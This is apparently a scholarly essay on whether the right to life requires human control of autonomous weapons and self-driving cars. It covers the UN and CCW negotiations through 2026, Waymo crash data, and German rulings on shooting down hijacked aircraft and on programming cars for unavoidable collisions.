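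The African comment is no more binding than the UN one, and a government can answer either one by arguing that the monitoring body has misread the treaty. The African comment also concerns only the African Charter, to which the United States, Russia and Israel are not parties.

### Which law governs in war

When the police use a weapon in peacetime, only human rights law applies. In war, both human rights law and humanitarian law may apply. Lawyers first try to interpret the two so that they agree. If that fails, they give priority to the *lex specialis*, the law made more specifically for the situation. For the conduct of hostilities, this is usually humanitarian law. Human rights law matters more the further one gets from the battlefield, for example in an occupied town.

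The International Court of Justice took this approach in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, but lawyers disagree about what it implies. The disagreement came up when the UN Human Rights Committee discussed the paragraph on armed conflict in its draft of General Comment 36. Canada and the United Kingdom objected that humanitarian law was the *lex specialis* and that the Committee should not superimpose human rights law on it. Shany answered that article 6 still applied (*Summary record of the 3547th meeting*, 2018).

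The draft described lethal force that complied with humanitarian law as "in principle" not arbitrary, and Shany proposed replacing "in principle" with "generally". Another member, Andreas Zimmermann, asked what the difference was and said he found it hard to imagine a killing in war that complied with humanitarian law but was still arbitrary. Shany said the only clear case concerned the law on when states may go to war. (An invading army might obey every rule about whom to attack even though its government had no right to invade.) But he thought it safe to leave room for other cases.

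If Zimmermann was right, using an autonomous weapon in compliance with humanitarian law cannot violate the right to life in war, except perhaps when the war itself is illegal, and human rights law adds no requirement of human control. In 2018, Shany did not mention autonomous weapons as a possible exception at this point in the discussion. In 2025, he and Shereshevsky argued that autonomous weapons might be one.

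The Committee and some states also disagree about whom the Covenant protects. The Committee adopted a paragraph that covers people outside a state's territory if the state's military activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". France and Norway complained that this went further than the European Court of Human Rights. The United States opposed applying the Covenant abroad, since it thinks the Covenant protects only people who are both within a state's territory and under its jurisdiction. On the American reading, an enemy soldier in another country has no claim against the United States under article 6, whatever that article requires.

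### An argument from silence

Shany and Shereshevsky's legal argument has roughly these steps:

1. Human rights law supports a requirement of meaningful human control, because the right to life includes a life with dignity, and dignity includes agency and choice.
2. Humanitarian law neither supports nor opposes such a requirement.
3. The two bodies of law therefore do not conflict on this point.
4. Where humanitarian law has no rule on a matter that human rights law addresses, human rights law can be the *lex specialis*, even in war.
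5. So human rights law can require meaningful human control of weapons on the battlefield.

Step 4 has some support from work on privacy and data protection. Scholars have argued that human rights law governs both during armed conflict, because humanitarian law hardly addresses them. Shany and Shereshevsky think the effect of autonomous weapons on dignity is a similar case, which nobody anticipated when states codified humanitarian law.

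The comparison with privacy is not very close, though. Humanitarian law has few rules on data but detailed rules on whom an army may kill and with what. A government could argue that these rules are complete, and that when they permit an attack on a combatant with a lawful weapon, they permit it whether or not a person makes the final decision. Shany and Shereshevsky would reply that the rules do not address whether being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity. But then any feature of killing that the rules do not mention, such as the distance from which a soldier fires, could count as a gap. Shany and Shereshevsky need a way to tell a real gap from a question that the law has answered by leaving armies free to choose.

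They acknowledge that step 1 is also uncertain. They base it partly on General Comment 36, which refers to the importance of personal autonomy for dignity but does not mention their argument about the freedom not to shoot. They add that courts and states have almost never applied human rights law to targeting decisions, and that nobody knows whether states would accept the argument.

Even if the legal argument succeeds, the requirement, like the one in their moral argument, is not absolute, because they think other considerations can also limit the right to life. It would put a heavy burden on a state that wanted to use the weapons, but it would not support a sweeping ban.

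Their requirement is also less demanding than some campaigners would like, since an operator only has to be able to intervene at some point during the attack. Even a careful decision made before launch does not satisfy it.

### The Martens clause

One could also look for the requirement in humanitarian law. The Martens clause of the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens, applies "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" to cases that no treaty rule covers. Someone could argue that autonomous weapons are such a case, and that humanity requires a person to control each attack.

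Lawyers dispute whether the clause only restates that custom and general principles still bind states, or creates duties that no treaty contains. Shany and Shereshevsky cite a passage in the International Court of Justice's nuclear weapons opinion that poses a difficulty for the second reading. The Court found no rule that made the legality of any weapon "dependent on a specific authorization". If states need no permission to use a new weapon, they may normally use it when no rule addresses it, within the general limits of humanitarian law.

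Humanitarian law has no explicit rule that soldiers must capture rather than kill a civilian who is taking part in the fighting. In a 2009 guide, the ICRC derived a duty to use the least harmful means from the principles of humanity and military necessity. Important states and commentators largely rejected it, which is a discouraging precedent for Shany and Shereshevsky's argument. They think they are in a better position because everyone accepts their starting point, that the law of war permits killing but never commands it. Everyone does accept it, but what Shany and Shereshevsky want to derive from it is controversial.

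Shany and Shereshevsky are more worried that military lawyers could use general principles too. If the principle of humanity can create new duties, military necessity might create new permissions, for example to attack a militant group's financial assets or refuse to let relief supplies through. Civilians could lose more from this than they would gain from a rule on autonomous weapons. So although Shany and Shereshevsky defend both routes through existing law, they would prefer states to write a specific rule.

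Public conscience is no easier to apply. Supporters can point out that most governments want new rules, which may be some evidence of public opinion. But a government's vote to negotiate a rule is at least as good evidence that it thinks the rule does not exist.

### The view that existing law is enough

Jensen argues that humanitarian law does not require direct human control over weapons, and he documents how much states disagree on the question. Customary international law depends on a general practice that states accept as law, and states can hardly have accepted a duty whose existence many of them dispute.

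The United States is the best-known example. In a 2020 submission that Shany and Shereshevsky cite, it maintained that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and it left open deploying fully autonomous ones without the express intention of a human operator. US Department of Defense policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This could mean that a person approves every target, or only that a commander decides sensibly where and when to switch the weapon on. The department also made this rule for itself and can change it, so the policy is weak evidence of a duty owed to anyone else.

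Other opponents of new rules also endorse human control in general terms. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia calls human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law. It adds that each state should decide on the form and methods of that control, and that it has heard no convincing argument for new restrictions. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye states that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control.

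Nearly every government can agree that humans should control weapons, as long as each can decide for itself what control means. This makes it hard to use their statements as evidence that existing law contains a definite requirement.

Opponents of such a requirement can also reasonably argue that existing law does not clearly impose one. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are mostly about whom an army attacks and what care it takes. If an army can follow them in some setting with an unsupervised weapon, it is not obvious which existing rule it has broken. A commander who knows her weapon well and sends it to a suitable place may have done her duty, even on the view that the rules address people because only people and states can have legal duties.

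### What a treaty might add

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN-backed talks in Geneva, the ICRC proposes banning some autonomous weapons but not all. It supports a ban on weapons whose effects in an attack the users cannot anticipate and limit. It also supports a ban on weapons designed or used to be triggered by the presence of people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

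For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would restrict targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are always military, whereas an army may borrow a civilian bus to carry troops and then return it. A weapon trained to attack the bus might strike it when it was carrying civilians again.

The ICRC describes these prohibitions and restrictions as additional to existing humanitarian law. But it also thinks that police might start using autonomous weapons that target people, and that this would probably be incompatible with the stricter human rights rules on police use of force. So the ICRC comes closer to saying that existing law forbids these weapons in policing than in war.

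Amoroso and Tamburrini define their default by the degree of human control rather than the kind of target. Under it, a person chooses each target unless states have agreed on an exception.

The two proposals can give different results for a weapon that spends an hour searching for tanks along an empty stretch of border with nobody watching it. The weapon might satisfy the ICRC's rules if its users can anticipate and limit its effects, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it until states agreed to allow it.

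I think the main attraction of their default is that a state that wants less human control has to convince others. If a treaty requires only "appropriate" control, each army will judge its own case and usually find that its own weapons pass. The disadvantage is that a state with a good case for an exception may have to wait years for agreement, and meanwhile its less accurate weapons may kill people a new weapon would not have killed. That would be a serious disadvantage if weapons with less human control turned out to be safer.

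### The negotiations up to November 2026

States have mostly discussed these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems in 2016. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

In 2019, the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons produced eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with international law, though it can take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. Another requires accountability, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control", but neither principle requires a person to act at the time of an attack.

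The group then worked on a draft, which it kept revising. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this draft, states should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that a human assesses the legal obligations.

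These are real limits, but people could meet most of them before launch. The weapon should be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism that destroys or disables it automatically. Under that wording, a weapon that nobody could deactivate would seem acceptable if it destroyed itself after an hour. Neither Shany and Shereshevsky nor Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider that meaningful human control.

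The draft's reason for calling for human judgement and control is also narrow: "to ensure the use and effects of LAWS are in compliance with international law". This is close to the safety argument, and it gives no reason to keep a person involved if a weapon would comply just as well alone. The draft requires individual accountability elsewhere, but only its request for "due regard for ethical considerations" leaves obvious room for the human-decision argument.

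The group's chair had moved the draft's passage on control from the part about existing humanitarian law to the obligations specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organization that follows the talks. This suggests that he saw control as something a new instrument would add, although Türkiye's statement shows that not every state reads the passage that way.

The right to life does not appear in the December draft, where the word "life" occurs only in "loss of life" and in references to a weapon's "life cycle". The draft does repeat the Martens clause, which it applies to combatants as well as civilians. It could cover human rights law only through its general references to international law. In comments on a later version, Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the phrase "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law) because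 it took "applicable international law" to include human rights law.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law and removed references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The references to human control and judgment remained. At the meeting recorded in the United Nations transcript, the group's chair described the scope slightly more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict". On the UN Human Rights Committee's view, that would still include article 6. Neither wording covers policing in peacetime.

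Cutting traceability leaves the accountability argument with less support in the text, because investigators need to find out how a weapon came to attack someone. The December draft had already asked only for "internal mechanisms" to investigate possible violations of humanitarian law. The families of the dead can still invoke the right to life to demand an effective investigation, but they would have to do so under the human rights treaties.

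Most governments wanted to go further. By the ICRC's count, 164 states supported an Austrian resolution at the UN General Assembly in late 2023 that stressed the urgent need to address the challenges these weapons raise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee in October 2026 that called for negotiating an instrument. Such resolutions show what governments want, but they don't bind anyone to a rule on weapons.

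Before the Convention's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

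On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, but the decision created no duty to keep weapons under human control. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

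Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to negotiate outside the Convention, where a few governments could not block the result. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated it this way. But such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the main producers of autonomous weapons might stay out.

A weak treaty could also make Shany and Shereshevsky's argument harder to defend, because the argument relies on humanitarian law having no rule about human control. If states adopt a binding rule that requires only "context-appropriate" control, governments can argue that humanitarian law now covers the matter and takes priority over any stricter requirement from the right to life. States could prevent this by adding a sentence to the treaty saying that it does not affect their obligations under human rights law.

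## Self-driving vehicles: when the right to life counts against human driving

The US government has treated human control of weapons and of vehicles in opposite ways. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) compare a 2012 Department of Defense directive, which asks for human judgment over the use of force, with the Department of Transportation's 2018 framework for automated vehicles, which no longer assumes that they need a human driver. Some states disagreed with the framework and passed laws that refer to human control, for example by requiring safety drivers.

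The two policies are less inconsistent than they look. According to the safety argument, people should keep control where that prevents wrongful deaths, and on the road the argument may go the other way:

1. The right to life requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent deaths on the road.
2. Automated vehicles kill fewer people than human drivers do.
3. Replacing human drivers with automated vehicles is a reasonable step.
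4. Therefore a state that insists on human drivers violates the right to life.

"Insists on human drivers" could mean that the state forbids driverless cars, or only that it lets people keep driving. It is much easier to argue that a state should allow driverless cars than that it should ban human driving.

### What states owe people on the road

In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights set out the duty in premise 1. In December 2004, another car hit Tănase's from behind and pushed it into a parked lorry. He survived, but his internal injuries and fractures needed at least 200 days of medical care. The criminal investigation ended without finding anyone at fault, and he complained that it had been inadequate. According to ECHRCaseLaw's *serious injury from car accident*, the Court held by 13 votes to 4 that the investigation had not violated his right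 to life.

The Court said in passing that the right to life requires states to have preventive measures "geared to ensuring public safety and minimising the number of road accidents". It required only an "appropriate set" of measures, and it did not compare one measure with another because the case was about an investigation. The word "minimising" is therefore weak support for a duty to adopt whichever technology causes the fewest accidents. To derive a duty to automate from the Court's statement, one would have to show that automated vehicles were available at a reasonable cost, that they saved lives on the roads in question, and that the state had no good reason to prefer lower speed limits or separate cycle lanes.

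The duty also includes enforcing traffic rules. In *Case of Smiljanić v. Croatia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had failed to do this before a repeat offender caused a fatal collision. The case supports banning drivers whom the authorities know to be dangerous, but it gives much less support to banning all human driving, because the ordinary driver has given the authorities no sign of being dangerous.

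A serious accident does not by itself show that the state has breached its duty to protect life. In another road case, summarised in Lexploria, the Court found by six votes to one that the state had not breached this duty. It treated the authorities' ability to establish the causes of the accident as part of the duty to investigate.

Tănase also relied on the articles that protect bodily integrity, without success. The Court held that injuries from chance or negligence are not "treatment" under article 3, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Bürli (2019), in *Grand Chamber limits the scope of Article 3 for non-state ill-treatment*, calls this a change in the case law. Article 8 did not apply either, partly because Tănase had chosen to drive on a public road and traffic rules had reduced the risk. An injured pedestrian has not chosen to drive, but she might well lose too,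 because nobody intended to hurt her. A road safety claim under the European Convention therefore has to rely mainly on the right to life, which also covers some people who survive.

### What the crash records show

Most of the evidence for premise 2 comes from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study that Waymo counts as its own research, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The researchers worked out human crash rates from police reports and state estimates of miles driven, and divided crashes into eleven types. Jang (2026) reports in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

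Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, it reports a reduction of 95 per cent, or about three crashes compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Because a 95 per cent interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 per cent, even if the human figure is exactly right.

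The crash rate for human drivers is also an estimate. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the number of injury crashes upward because people do not report about 32 per cent of them to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

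The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that automated vehicle companies must send to the federal road safety agency. Until 2025, these had to include contacts so slight that no ordinary driver would have told the police. So the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They kept the doubtful cases, which counted against Waymo.

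That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo's rate was 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The analysis is independent except for the mileage data, which come from Waymo. Waymo also quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

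The two analyses differ most on San Francisco, where Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The second estimate is lower partly because it covers the whole urbanized area and does not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's own latest rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90 per cent below its estimate for human drivers but 47 per cent below that of Teoh and colleagues. The latter comparison is unfair to Waymo, whose figure includes injuries that the police may never hear about, but it shows how much the result depends on which human drivers are chosen for comparison.

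The results also vary by who or what the car hits. The two columns below measure different things. Teoh and colleagues compare rates of all police-reportable crashes over 50 million miles, while Waymo counts only crashes with injuries over 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) | Waymo: injury crashes | Waymo: injury crashes expected from human drivers |
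|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) | 7 | 93 |
| Cyclist | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) | 9 | 65 |
| Motorcyclist | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) | 8 | 43 |
| Front to rear | 0.30 (0.19 to 0.47) | 88 | 169 |

The unfavorable figure for cyclists in the first column comes from three crashes and is compatible with a large reduction or a large increase. Waymo's later count suggests a reduction. The last two columns show the smallest improvement in front-to-rear crashes, and in most of those another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. Jang finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes across all companies, driverless cars struck the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This ratio would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they braked so abruptly that people kept running into them, but Jang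 finds no sign of that in the rear-end crashes.

Injuries are lower partly because many driverless cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures somebody. Fewer injuries are a benefit whatever the reason, but empty cars also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that more traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. If there were 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, total mileage would have to more than triple for the number of crashes to return to its earlier level.

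All these rates are for Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate theirs. General Motors' Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It would be a mistake for a state to license every automated vehicle because of Waymo's record, just as it would be to license every driver because some are careful.

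A good average safety record can also hide a particular fault. In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, began investigating a Waymo car that had hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. One such crash hardly affects the crash rate per million miles, but investigators may find out whether the car drives badly around schools.

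IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government require companies to report mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. This would be cheap compared with replacing a country's cars. For now, the duty to protect life seems to give a stronger reason to collect this information than to make anyone switch to an automated car.

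### What the mileage cannot show about deaths

Premise 2 is about deaths, for which there is less evidence. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving an automated vehicle in their data. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect only 1.1 in Waymo's 50 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of no fatal crash.

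At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its three or so crashes in that category could include anything from no fatal crash to three. With none, the fleet would almost certainly be less deadly than human drivers, since an equally deadly one would get that result only about once in 400 times. With three, the result would be much less clear, because an equally deadly fleet would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. (Waymo also leaves a case out of the category until it has the police report, so the count may rise.)

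It is reasonable to expect a fleet that causes far fewer serious injuries to cause fewer deaths too. But this inference from serious-injury crashes to fatal ones might fail if the vehicles' rare mistakes were unusually deadly. It also does not extend to freeways or snow, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers only cities with no appreciable snowfall.

### Whether to ban human driving

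Robert Sparrow, whose argument about responsibility gaps is directed against autonomous weapons, and Mark Howard have made a case for eventually banning human driving. Perhaps the simplest way to see why somemight want such a ban is to compare it with the ban on drunk driving. States forbid drunk driving, even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, because a drunk driver exposes others to much more risk than a sober one would and could easily take a taxi. On Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars do. If that figure held everywhere, and driverless cars were cheap and available to everyone, a sober driver would also be exposing others to much more risk than necessary, and could take a driverless taxi instead.

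The argument is about the future, because Waymo's figures come from only five urban areas. Banning human driving today would leave most people unable to travel, so a state could hardly call it a reasonable step.

The comparison is also unfair to careful drivers. The human crash rate includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so, as Teoh and colleagues point out, it measures how people actually drive and not how well they could. Waymo has tested its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, but there is no crash rate for real drivers in that state because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A careful driver can reasonably say that the figure of 5.6 does not apply to her. The state could answer that it cannot tell in advance who will be careful, though that answer gets weaker as cars get better at detecting drunk or distracted drivers.

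People who love driving lose something if human driving is banned, even if they can still go anywhere as passengers. Driving is a skill and a pleasure, and for some people a livelihood. It also gives people some independence from whoever runs the taxis, since a company or government that controls every car can decide who travels and record where they go. These interests don't give anyone a right to kill pedestrians, but they are a reason for a state to try less restrictive measures before a ban.

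Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a hypothetical region, that alcohol locks and speed limiters would prevent 40 of these deaths, and that replacing every driver with a machine would prevent 80. Supporters of a ban on human driving should then count only the 40 additional lives it would save beyond those measures. Forty lives may be enough to justify a ban. But if most people switched to driverless cars voluntarily, a ban would save even fewer additional lives, and the case for it would be weaker.

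Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with self-driving cars or with human drivers, so an objection based on consent would apply to both. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that, after Waymo cars had killed animals, San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder urged California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether autonomous cars could operate in their communities. If every bystander's consent were necessary, nobody could drive, and the objection would count more heavily against whichever kind of car was more dangerous. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

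The objection is stronger when it concerns testing. Before anyone knows whether a system is safer than a human driver, testing it puts pedestrians at risk, and the company gets most of the benefit. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe. A vote would give the people at risk some say, but it is a poor substitute for each person's consent, because a majority can outvote the cyclists who face most of the danger. A majority could also vote to keep human drivers, who would then kill people who had not consented either.

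There is a further problem if the total falls while some people's risk rises. Simpson and Müller's discussion of robots included a policy that saved lives overall by exposing a minority to more danger, and it seemed wrong. Driverless cars would resemble that policy if they were much safer at intersections but worse near schools. The children could then object to them whatever happened to the average. Waymo's figures show fewer injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists alike, so there is no sign of this so far, but those categories are broad. A state could deal with the problem by keeping the cars away from schools until they improved, much as an army could keep autonomous weapons out of towns. (Programming a car to prefer one victim to another when it cannot avoid a collision raises a different problem.)

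Risk can also change over time. Unlike a bad driver, who endangers people near one car, a bad software update could endanger people near every car in the fleet at once. A state that allowed only automated vehicles would have no human drivers to fall back on while engineers fixed the fault. This is a reason to require companies to introduce updates gradually, and perhaps also to prevent one company's software from driving every car.

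### Brakes that do not wait for the driver

European Union law requires new cars to have automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. So the law already requires a machine to intervene in a decision on which a pedestrian's life may depend, and very few people think this violates the pedestrian's rights.

This is awkward for a broad version of the human-decision argument. If the right to life included a claim that a person take every decision that gravely affects one's life or body, the pedestrian saved by software could complain that no person had made the decision. Hard braking can also throw a passenger forward or cause a collision from behind, and braking on a false alarm can do either for no benefit, so it is not enough to reply that the machine only ever helps. The engineers know this and accept some risk to the people behind in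 order to protect the people in front.

A defender of the argument can say that the claim concerns only decisions to harm someone, while the brake exists to prevent harm. This restriction is sensible and still covers autonomous weapons, but it makes the argument mostly irrelevant to traffic, because a driverless car is not meant to hit anyone either. Heyns treats self-driving cars differently for this reason.

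Automatic emergency braking fits the safety argument better, but it reverses the usual roles, since the machine is the fail-safe for the driver's mistakes. A fail-safe's value depends on how many errors it catches and how many it adds, whether it is a braking system or a person reviewing a machine's recommendations. This test gives no reason to prefer a human in that role.

An insurance study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) suggests that self-driving cars are safer than cars with both a human driver and a machine that can overrule her. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than the latest generation of human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. The small difference between these figures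 suggests that driver assistance closes little of the gap between human-driven cars and Waymo's. The comparison is not fully independent, because the insurer Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo.

The other combination is a machine that drives and a person who supervises. Comparing it with driverless cars matters most to the safety argument, because a supervisor might catch some of the machine's errors. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes in both supervised and driverless Waymo cars, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars because Waymo publishes mileage only for cars without a driver. IIHS warns that, in ordinary cars with partial automation, supervising is monotonous and wears down people's attention, and many drivers trust the system too much. A professional safety driver may do better. Until someone publishes the mileage for supervised cars, nobody can tell from these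 data whether removing the safety driver increases or reduces deaths.

### How the law replaced the driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Read literally, this rules out a car with nobody at the wheel. Under article 34bis, in force since 2022, the requirement of a driver is met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its laws on operation. The article permits states to allow such vehicles but does not oblige them to, so it does not support a duty to automate.

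Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct from indirect control. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a human, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance, which they can establish through design and testing. A driver has direct control. As states have allowed cars to operate without a driver, they have relied more on indirect control and have had to decide who else should be responsible for the car.

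Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires "technical supervision" by a natural person outside the car, who can deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The vehicles may drive only in approved areas. The supervisor can approve a way round a fallen tree, but if a child runs into the road, the car has to brake by itself, because the supervisor is not driving and may not be watching. The supervisor's role therefore does more for accountability than for safety in an emergency. Blaming the supervisor for a collision that she had no chance to prevent would be unfair in the same way as blaming a driver whose alarm sounded too late.

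The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities among several parties. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A person in the car who can take over, the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives while the system is on, but keeps other duties, such as insurance. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. This is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted from tracing, since the law establishes beforehand who must understand and answer for what. But there may still be no individual at the company who understands the system, and fining the company would not satisfy those who think that a death sometimes calls for punishing a person.

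The Act also requires the government to aim for a level of vehicle safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Waymo and Teoh and colleagues compare driverless cars with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones, so their results do not directly show that the cars meet the British standard. However, the large reductions they found make this more likely.

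## Deciding in advance whom a vehicle will endanger

Even a car that drives better than a careful and competent human will sometimes be unable to avoid a collision. If it can still steer, its software needs a rule for where to go, and engineers may have written that rule years earlier, without knowing whom it would endanger. Writing such a rule in advance may not be the kind of human decision that the right to life might demand. Germany was the first country to adopt a national law with a rule for such collisions, and lawyers there had to take account of an earlier case about an aeroplane.

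### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed peacefully. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order. Six people who often flew complained that the law let the state kill the victims of a crime.

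The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the power down, partly because of constitutional limits on what the armed forces may do and partly because the Court found that the law violated the right to life of passengers and crew. The German constitution lets parliament limit the right to life by statute, but the Court reads that right together with human dignity, which forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. The people on board could neither influence what was happening nor escape it, and the state would kill them "as a means to save others".

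The Court rejected several defences of the law. One was that people who board a plane consent to the air force shooting it down if hijackers seize it, which the Court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers were doomed anyway. The Court answered that a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live, and that people on the ground could rarely be sure how long the passengers had. A pilots' association had told the Court that interceptor crews can learn little about what is happening inside another plane, so the order to shoot might well come too early.

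Another defence was that the state also has to protect the lives of people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that duty but held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means. If the state does not fire, it fails to save the people the hijackers kill, but if it does, it kills innocent people itself, and the Court did not think that saving others could justify this. It had no such objection to shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, because they could turn back at any time and the state would be holding them responsible for their own choice.

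Under the law, a minister would have decided on the day whether to shoot down a particular plane, which is about as much human control as anyone asks for. So the argument that a human must decide cannot explain what was wrong with the law. The Court objected that parliament had declared such killings lawful, and did not decide how criminal law should treat a shooting that happened anyway.

### The ethics commission and the statute

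The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), drew up twenty rules for self-driving cars. Germany's transport minister had appointed it, and a former judge of the Constitutional Court, Udo Di Fabio, chaired it. It wanted engineers to prevent dilemmas from arising at all, for example by improving brakes or limiting where the cars may drive. For accidents that are still unavoidable, its main rules were these:

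- The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Engineers may not program it to choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition.
- They may not offset victims against one another, though "programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".
- People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

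The commission also held that nobody can standardise true dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, because they depend on the actual situation and on how the people in it behave. It compared the programmer with a driver. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but she may not be culpable. The criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a similar case in 1951, in which a railway official diverts a runaway wagon away from a crowded train and kills three workers. A court can excuse him afterwards, because he had only moments and both choices were terrible, but the excuse does not make his act lawful. Engineers who write the same choice into software have plenty of time, so they would need the law to permit it.

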